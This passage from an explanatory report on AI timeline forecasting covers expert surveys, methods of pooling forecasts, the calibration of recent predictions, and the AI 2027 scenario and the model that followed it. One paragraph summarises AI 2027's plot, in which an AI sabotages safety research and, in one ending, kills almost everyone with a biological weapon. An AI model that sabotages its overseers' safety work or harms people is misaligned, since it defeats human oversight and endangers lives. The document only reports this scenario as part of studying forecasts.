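A second change of wording had a larger effect. The researchers asked another 774 respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled curve reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet the 2016 and 2022 rounds also had gaps of more than 60 years.

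Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but listed several possibilities. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

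Writers who use the survey can pick whichever date they prefer. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He therefore recommends merging the answers to both questions, with equal weight, into a single curve. His merged curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

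Merging makes selective quotation harder, but a reader who sees only the merged figure of 2073 would miss the most important finding. If a small change of wording moves the median by seven decades, many respondents probably had no settled distribution before they read the question.

### Two ways to average curves

Suppose two experts each give a bell curve for AI's arrival, with medians of 2030 and 2060 and a standard deviation of 5 years for both.

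Averaging cumulative probabilities means averaging, for each year, the two experts' chances of arrival by then. The early expert gives an 84% chance of arrival by 2035 and the late expert gives almost none, so the pooled chance is 42%. The pooled distribution has two peaks, at 2030 and 2060, and almost no probability halfway between them. Cotra used this kind of mixture to combine her hypotheses, and Grace used it to combine her respondents' answers.

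Averaging percentiles means averaging the two experts' dates at each percentile. The medians average to 2045, and the 75th percentiles, 2033 and 2063, average to 2048. The result is a single bell curve that peaks at 2045 and has the same 5-year standard deviation as each expert's curve.

| | Median | Middle half of the probability | Chance by 2035 | Chance from 2040 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
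| Early expert | 2030 | 2027–2033 | 84% | 2% |
| Late expert | 2060 | 2057–2063 | almost 0% | 2% |
| Averaged probabilities | 2045 | 2030–2060 | 42% | 2% |
| Averaged percentiles | 2045 | 2042–2048 | 2% | 68% |

Both pooled curves have a median of 2045, so the median alone can't distinguish them. But the curve made by averaging percentiles puts 68% of the probability in a decade to which each expert gave 2%. A government that planned around that curve would almost ignore the possibility of arrival by 2035, which the expert with the earlier forecast considered very likely.

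Averaging percentiles makes sense when people's answers differ only because of random error, like readings from several thermometers. Experts on AI often disagree because they have different theories of how it will develop, so a mixture of their distributions is more suitable, as it was for Cotra's competing hypotheses.

Averaging dates also fails when anyone answers "never". Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because "never" counts as a probability of zero in each year's average.

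Adamczewski used the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean. The median is convenient because it gives the same result whether the analyst works year by year or percentile by percentile. It also produces a narrower distribution than the mean of probabilities, because a minority with extreme views has less influence on it. He had very little confidence that using the median was an improvement. The narrower curve would be a mistake if the minority knew something that the majority didn't.

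A pooled curve doesn't show how far the respondents disagree. On whether machines will be able to do all occupations by 2100, the respondents' fitted probabilities form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, much like those of the two imaginary experts. The narrow band around the pooled curve in the original graph showed only how precisely the sample had measured the average. Adamczewski replaced it with a band that contains the middle half of respondents. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, that band runs from 1% to 60%. Many researchers seem unaware of how widely they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the date of high-level machine intelligence differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much".

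### A panel that answers every month

Each AI Impacts round draws a new sample, so a change in the pooled date could come from different respondents as well as changed opinions. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same people answer new questions about once a month and will answer some of the old ones again. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

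Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and spent a median of 44 minutes on each one. Some groups were more willing to join than others. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to match the invited group, and the results did not change meaningfully.

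For most numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The institute offers prizes for accuracy under a scoring rule designed for percentiles. For the 25th percentile, the rule penalizes each unit above the outcome three times as much as each unit below it. A panelist who gives their true 25th percentile sees a one-in-four chance that the outcome will fall below the answer, bringing the triple penalty, and a three-in-four chance that it will fall above, bringing the single penalty. These risks balance, so moving the answer in either direction would raise the panelist's expected penalty. For the 75th percentile, the penalties are reversed.

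Murphy and colleagues then fit a curve to the three answers. They use a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on one side, such as investment, and a beta distribution for those with limits on both sides, such as percentages. Half of each person's probability lies below the lowest answer or above the highest, and the choice of curve largely determines how that half is spread. The researchers warn that their results may be less reliable in these outer ranges, which include very fast and very slow progress.

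The pooled distribution is again an average of probabilities, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the average variance of the individual distributions, which measures how unsure each person is, and the variance of their means, which measures how much people disagree. For the experts with medians of 2030 and 2060, the individual variance is 5² = 25 and the variance from disagreement is 15² = 225, so disagreement accounts for 90% of the total. Across the panel's questions, it accounted for 51%.

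In one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. Their median answer was 18%. Their median answers for the 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from about 7% to 35%. The pooled range is wider because it includes disagreement among the experts. It would be too wide if every expert's own ranges already contained the truth as often as they should. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces miscalibrated ones.

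Despite careful elicitation, the wording of one question made its answers ambiguous. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of that year. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, objected that this misreported the result. A panelist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will, but only the second panelist's answer is a probability of rapid progress.

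### What changed in nine months

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the experts' median date for agreement that AGI exists was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a similar median of 2047 for superforecasters. The first three waves had no question about the date of AGI, so any change in these medians since 2025 is unknown.

The experts' date is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts result. In 2023, AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, including physical ones. Two and a half years of fast progress later, the panel's experts gave 2050 for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work, which seems an easier target. The panel also includes economists and policy specialists, and most panelists may take some years to agree that AGI exists. But wording affected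 the answers in the AI Impacts survey, so a comparison between two different questions is weak evidence.

The institute repeated one question from the first wave, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

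Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. About 15% of the repeat participants raised their expected level by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and the rest changed it by one point or less. In the eighth wave, experts still gave level 8 the highest probability, 35%, with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

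One forecast in the same wave was nearly reached while the survey was still open. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take humans. The figure was 1.5 hours when the wave began on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours.

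### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its calibration against. Short-range questions offer a partial check. The AI Digest, which runs public forecasting surveys, collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI compared them with what happened. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and a little over a third usually did.

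| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
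| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. (Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the share for that question may be slightly off.) The median for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, but most respondents' ranges included the actual score. The clearest failure was revenue, where the median was about half the true figure and 42% of the ranges missed it.

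The total of 77% is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from about 900 ranges but only seven outcomes. If everyone had given the same range for revenue, the share of ranges containing the outcome would have been either 0% or 100%, so each share depends partly on how much respondents disagreed. The people who chose to add a range may also have been more careful than the rest.

These forecasters were also unusual in that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The panel's experts expected slower progress, and their forecasts for FrontierMath were less accurate. In 2025 their median forecast for the best AI score at the end of 2030 was 75%, and only 23% of them gave a median of 90% or more. Todd reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

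Forecasts of AI revenue and the use of AI at work were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd, a member of the panel, also checked five of his own forecasts. Three outcomes were inside his ranges or on course to be: the length of tasks that AI can complete, the share of work that AI assists, and company revenue. His other two forecasts were far too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He had expected 23% by the same date on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

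If Todd's ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel usually requests, about half of the outcomes should fall outside them, so two misses out of five would not suggest overconfidence. But both misses erred in the same direction, as did his worst forecast, a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by December 2027. Todd cites a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that OpenAI published in September 2026.

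Other groups had also expected a long wait for that result. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, the pooled curve for solving such a problem reached 50% in about 2050. In the December 2024 round, with over 1,000 researchers, the median was about 2054. The panel's median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance by 2040, which is consistent with a solution in 2026. OpenAI's solution came decades before the AI researchers' medians, but we can't tell from the medians alone how much probability the researchers had given to the next two or three years.

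Murphy and colleagues hope that accuracy on short-range questions will help identify whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust, though someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about how much the tests matter. The 2025 survey offers little support for this hope so far. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on the five technical tests between people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later.

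Todd traces many of his own errors to a choice between two trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would keep that pace or return to the older one. He often forecast a point halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued. These forecasts have the same weakness as the 2045 peak from averaging percentiles, because neither trend led to the halfway point. A distribution with one peak for each trend would have shown both possibilities, and its upper peak would have been close to what happened.

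## AI 2027: a scenario published beside a distribution

A scenario has to follow one course of events, so its writer can't hedge between two trends by forecasting a point halfway between them, as Todd could. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which events move fast, alongside numerical forecasts with probability distributions for the main dates. Several newspapers still treated the year in the title as the forecast.

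### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, wrote a first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, the founder of the Center for AI Policy, worked on every part of the story, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

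The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario up to mid-2025, then the next period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and China steals its best model in early 2027. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design that works, though nobody has enough time to be sure of that beforehand.

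The authors considered the race ending more likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too confident of disaster. They also tried to write a hopeful ending that would still work if making the AI safe took longer than two or three months, but every version needed geopolitics they found unrealistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

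Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing of *AI 2027* began, but it was 2028 by publication, and his co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still the mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, the year he thought most likely, and because moving the story would have taken a lot of rewriting. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so roughly four outcomes in five would be slower. In a skewed distribution, the most likely year can be earlier than most of the outcomes.

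### The argument over concreteness

Kokotajlo and his co-authors complain that claims about the future are often too vague to check. They wanted theirs to be specific enough for others to dispute now and grade later. They also say that writing a complete scenario made them notice questions they had not considered.

Kokotajlo had some evidence that a scenario can work as a forecast. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had published a shorter one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted US limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten also lists its mistakes. Kokotajlo had put the export limits in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which had not appeared by the time of the post. Readers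 could grade each of these claims within four years, whereas a distribution over AGI dates would have given them very little to grade in that time.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that government planners could prepare for AI scenarios without first agreeing on their probability, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. They add that knowing an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official judge whether a policy would change that chance. A story that includes causes and decisions at least suggests where a policy might make a difference.

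Some critics rejected the story outright. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared it with a Netflix thriller and called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. A more useful criticism is that one vivid story can crowd out the alternatives. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. He also said that the title led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected. The two endings don't solve this problem, because both begin with superhuman AI in 2027 and neither shows a world in which it takes until 2040.

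### Why detail lowers probability

The steps of a story are rarely independent, so the probability of the whole story is found by multiplying the probability of each step given the earlier ones. If a story has twenty steps and each of these probabilities is 80%, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1%. If each is 95%, the result is about 36%.

AI 2027 had to specify goals for its AI, and Lifland recalled giving the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The exact story therefore can't be more likely than that, however plausible the rest is.

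A scenario's low probability isn't a fault in itself, because any detailed account of the next five years, including the one that turns out to be true, would look very unlikely in advance. Readers go wrong when they confuse the probability of the whole story with the probability of its main claim. For example, superhuman AI could still arrive in 2027 even if China never steals a model.

Writing a story step by step can also make it too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of some startling event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include one, although the chance of at least one in three years is about two-thirds (1 − 0.97^36). The authors tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they probably included too few surprises.

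A writer who gives every stage of a scenario its median length will usually reach the end before their own median date for it. Lifland's median for the time between AI that automates coding and AI that beats top experts at everything was about 1.25 years. Yet his median dates for the two milestones were three years apart, because either stage might take very long and the possible delays add up.

### Why detailed stories seem more likely

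By the rules of probability, each added detail should make readers more doubtful of a scenario. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that a detail can instead make a scenario seem more likely if it supplies a cause.

In April 1982 the two psychologists asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to judge the probability of several events in 1983, choosing from nine categories that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because any flood that fits the second description also fits the first. Yet the students who judged the second event gave higher estimates.

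Tversky and Kahneman then tried similar questions on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Many had used scenarios in their work. The table gives the geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the influence of a few very high answers.

| Event in 1983 | Judged by | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | California earthquake | 3.1% |
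| Complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That probability is higher than the probability of both occurring, and it raises people's estimate for the two together.

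Different people judged the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning an invasion of Poland may have reminded forecasters of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. But people also make the mistake when they see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer statement was the choice of 58%. Only 29% chose it when it gave the age of an unrelated man, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused much of the error.

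Showing both statements has its own weakness, since students may have read "he had a heart attack" as "he had one and is not over 55". The forecasting questions avoid this problem because, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break could not have read it as a break without an invasion. Together, the two designs make it hard to explain the whole effect as a misunderstanding.

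These scenarios were one sentence long, so the experiments can't show how much *AI 2027* changed anyone's beliefs, but they do suggest that readers might neglect some futures. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make outcomes reached by a chain of likely steps seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Slow AI progress may be an outcome of the second kind. It could result from a war, a new law, a shortage of chips or a technical dead end, but each makes a weaker story than a race to superintelligence. Tversky and Kahneman still considered scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge probability.

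### How newspapers read the revision

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new forecasting model with later dates. The Independent gave 2027 as the original most likely year for automated coding and 2034 as the "revised prediction" for superintelligence. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie said the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027.

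Lifland replied in January 2026 with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which criticized articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and Inc. All except Inc had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. The Washington Post had also compared that most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median.

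The same four newspapers had attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The model's website let visitors choose whose inputs to use and defaulted to Lifland's, which gave later dates. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had also wrongly implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. In November 2025, the authors had added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was a mode.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. These like-for-like changes are smaller than the seven-year delay a reader would have seen by comparing 2027 with the Independent's 2034. The article itself put the delay at about three years.

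The authors accept part of the blame. They had not displayed their old medians or new modes prominently, and the website named Lifland only in text beside the graphs. They have since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. The title probably did more harm than the website, because it showed every reader a single year without the range around it.

### Percentiles, charts and words

A short table could have prevented the confusion between modes and medians. The one below describes two invented lognormal forecasts for AGI, with modes and medians close to Kokotajlo's.

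| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2027 | 1 year |
| Mode | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | 1 year |
| Median | Mid-2028 | Start of 2031 | 2.5 years |
| 90th percentile | Spring 2032 | Mid-2040 | 8 years |
| Chance by the end of 2027 | 39% | 14% | −25 points |

A journalist could truthfully report a delay of one year or of two and a half, but not of three and a half, which compares the old mode with the new median. Most of the change in the table is in the late tail, while the early dates moved by only a year. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's actual forecast after the revision still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

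Weather experiments by Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington, which Raftery cites, suggest that the public can understand both percentiles and probabilities of bad weather, but the wording has to match the decision. In one experiment, people deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when given the probability of winds above 20 knots and far more when given the probability of winds below it. An official deciding whether to prepare for AGI before 2028 therefore needs the chance of arrival before 2028 more than the median date. Joslyn's group also found that people understood "10% chance" better than "1 time in 10", although earlier research had favored the second form.

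A chart with a peak at 2027 and most of its area to the right would have corrected the impression of confidence, provided readers looked at the area as well as the peak. The evidence on charts is mixed. Joslyn's group found that a small pie icon caused fewer misunderstandings about the chance of rain than a bar or a shaded question mark. Fan charts show a forecast as bands of probability spreading into the future. In 2024, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke criticized the Bank of England's fan charts as hard to interpret and recommended more use of scenarios. The Bank began to publish scenarios regularly the next year, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026). However, Bernanke's criticism was an expert's judgment, not a test of what readers understood.

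A reader of Lifland's correction suggested a verbal scale in which each phrase stands for a fixed range of probabilities. If "unlikely" meant 10% to 30%, the authors could have called AGI by the end of 2027 "unlikely" in January 2026, and the phrase would have fitted in a headline. But it would have hidden the difference between 12% and 28%, and would not have distinguished modes from medians. The weather experiments tested numbers and icons, so they don't show whether readers would interpret such words by their official meaning.

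### Giving each scenario a weight

The Federal Reserve has long presented scenarios alongside probability distributions without connecting them. In December 2018, its staff briefed the committee that sets interest rates on a scenario in which a recession began in financial markets, but gave no probability for it. In the same chapter, they included a probability distribution for economic growth without identifying what might cause a bad result. Adrian and colleagues, economists and statisticians who include Federal Reserve and International Monetary Fund staff, propose a way to connect scenarios and distributions.

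They treat each scenario as a conditional distribution, meaning the spread of outcomes to expect if the scenario's assumptions hold. They then combine these distributions in a mixture, as Cotra did with her hypotheses. For three scenarios, the mixture is

f(y) = α₁p₁(y) + α₂p₂(y) + α₃p₃(y),

where y is the outcome, p₁ to p₃ are the scenarios' distributions, and α₁ to α₃ are weights that add up to 1. Cotra set her weights by judgment. Adrian and colleagues choose the weights that bring the mixture closest to a reference distribution from another source, such as a survey or a statistical model.

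Suppose a survey gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2028, 30% from 2028 to 2032, 25% from 2033 to 2040, and 20% after that or never. A forecaster has written three scenarios, with these made-up distributions:

| | Before 2028 | 2028–2032 | 2033–2040 | Later or never | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Steady | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Slow | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 25% |
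| Mixture | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% | |

These are the only weights that match the survey exactly. With them, the fast scenario contributes 20 of the 25 percentage points of probability before 2028 (0.25 × 80%), and the steady scenario contributes the other 5 (0.5 × 10%).

Real scenarios rarely match a reference exactly, so Adrian and colleagues need a measure of closeness. They use

∫ f(y)p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy,

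where p(y) is the reference distribution. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether to draw a number from the mixture or from the reference. A guesser sees the number and names each source with a probability equal to its chance of having produced it. The integral is the share of guesses that are wrong. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two distributions are identical.

For the table, a sum over the four periods replaces the integral. The best weights score 0.5 and equal weights score 0.496. Without the slow scenario, the best mixture is about 20% fast and 80% steady. It scores 0.480 and gives only 8% to "later or never", compared with 20% in the survey. Both endings of *AI 2027* would count as the fast scenario, since they differ only after the AI has arrived. The fast scenario alone scores 0.31.

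The 25% weight covers every story with the same spread of arrival dates as *AI 2027*, so the exact story may have a probability well below 1%. Adrian and colleagues warn that weights are probabilities only when the scenarios don't overlap, cover every possibility and come from the same model as the reference. Otherwise, a high weight means only that a scenario helps to match the reference. If two scenarios imply the same outcome, the match can't determine how to divide the weight between them, so the researchers dropped one of two scenarios from 2007 that both implied growth of 1.9%.

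The 2007 case shows how much the choice of reference distribution matters. In December 2007, when the Great Recession began, the Federal Reserve Board staff's most severe domestic scenario was a credit crunch in which the economy shrank by 0.4%. Adrian and colleagues matched the staff's scenarios to two distributions from the time. One came from the New York Fed and, after some conversion, gave a 25% chance that the economy would shrink. The other, from a survey of professional forecasters, gave a 7% chance.

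The credit crunch received a weight of 24% with the New York Fed's distribution and 1% with the survey. The 24% was the maximum, because the method doesn't let any scenario outweigh the staff's main forecast. The mixture still gave too little probability to a deep recession, because the staff had not written a severe enough scenario. The mixture came closer to the survey, but only because the survey gave so little probability to bad outcomes. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, also found that mixtures can fall well short of the reference unless some scenarios are extreme.

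The weights for December 2018 also varied, although the economy was calm. The financial recession had a weight of 7% under one of the Federal Reserve System's distributions and 0.3% under another.

AI forecasters would have even more trouble than economists in choosing a reference distribution. Economists can check a distribution for growth against decades of data, while respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave median answers 69 years apart to two similar questions. The weights on any set of AI scenarios would depend heavily on which answer the forecaster trusted. But even a rough reference distribution can show which outcomes lack a scenario. The *AI 2027* authors had medians of 2028 or later, so each put at least half of their probability on years for which they had written no scenario of AI's arrival.

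## The AI Futures Model: simulation, quarterly revision and a surprise

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with a simulation, which could cover the late dates for which no scenario had been written. The AI Futures Model replaced that simulation in December, and the forecasts were revised in April, August and November 2026. The November revision followed evidence to which the model had given very little probability.

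### The earlier model and its critic

The April 2025 model forecast a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly beyond the AI coder that a company would keep over its human engineers. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In many runs, each doubling of the horizon took about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings then take 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

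In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the ability of present AI hardly affected the model's forecast. On this curve, a superhuman coder ten doublings away would arrive in 29 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, the coder would be 20 doublings away but would arrive only about 11 months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be 45 months. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly and that the authors had given little reason for choosing it.

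Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the idea that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. An AI that can finish tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. That makes acceleration plausible at some point, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right rate. The AI Futures Project records that Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He attributed the change to the corrections and to "downlift", the finding in a METR experiment that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers.

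### How the new model works

The AI Futures Model follows a leading AI company through time. The authors supply projections of its human workforce and of the computation it can use for training and experiments. The model then repeats a loop:

1. It multiplies the training computation by the efficiency of the company's software. The product, called effective compute, sets how capable the company's AI is.
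2. More capable AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model adds AI and human work together to get the total amount of coding labor.
3. More capable AI also has better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
4. Coding labor and experimental computation determine how many experiments the company can run. Research taste determines how much it learns from each.
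5. The resulting research makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute. Further improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

If better AI adds research effort faster than improvements become harder to find, progress accelerates, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress slows unless the company adds people or computation.

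The authors do not know how strong any of these effects is, so each of them assigns probability distributions to the uncertain parameters, such as the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon that an automated coder would need, and the rate at which research taste improves. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws one value from each distribution, simulates the company's history with those values, and records when each milestone arrives. It then repeats this with new draws. The cumulative probability of a milestone by a given date is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then.

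Running the model once with every parameter at its median can give a different date from the median of all the runs. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 12 months, and the number of doublings needed is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 8. The table shows the wait in months for each combination.

| | 3 doublings | 4 doublings | 8 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months each | 9 | 12 | 24 |
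| 5 months each | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 months each | 36 | 48 | 96 |

The median parameters, 5 months per doubling and 4 doublings, give a wait of 20 months. But five of the nine waits are longer than that, and the median wait is 24 months. A slow parameter can outweigh a fast one because the slow values are further from the median than the fast values are.

### From the model's output to a forecast

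The authors get their all-things-considered forecasts by adjusting the model's output for what they think it leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland put the automated coder about 1.5 years later than the model did, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. He put AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about 1.5 years earlier. The authors call this top-expert-dominating AI and use it as their definition of AGI. Lifland thought the model's progress between the two milestones was too slow because it omitted AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy. His two adjustments cut the gap between the milestones from about six years to three.

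Halstead made similar corrections in August by changing the runs themselves. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, he gave each run a maximum time between the automated coder and top-expert AI, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays that a mathematical model might miss.

It is hard to tell whether such adjustments improve accuracy. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while one version of the old model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he thought his own date looked better. By November he expected AI to surpass both human coders and human researchers in 2027, which would make both dates too late.

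### April and August 2026

In the April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for top-expert AI about 1.5 years earlier.

Much of the evidence came from METR's time horizons. New models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Further evidence came from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which had found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a rate that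 would put the automated coder in 2028.

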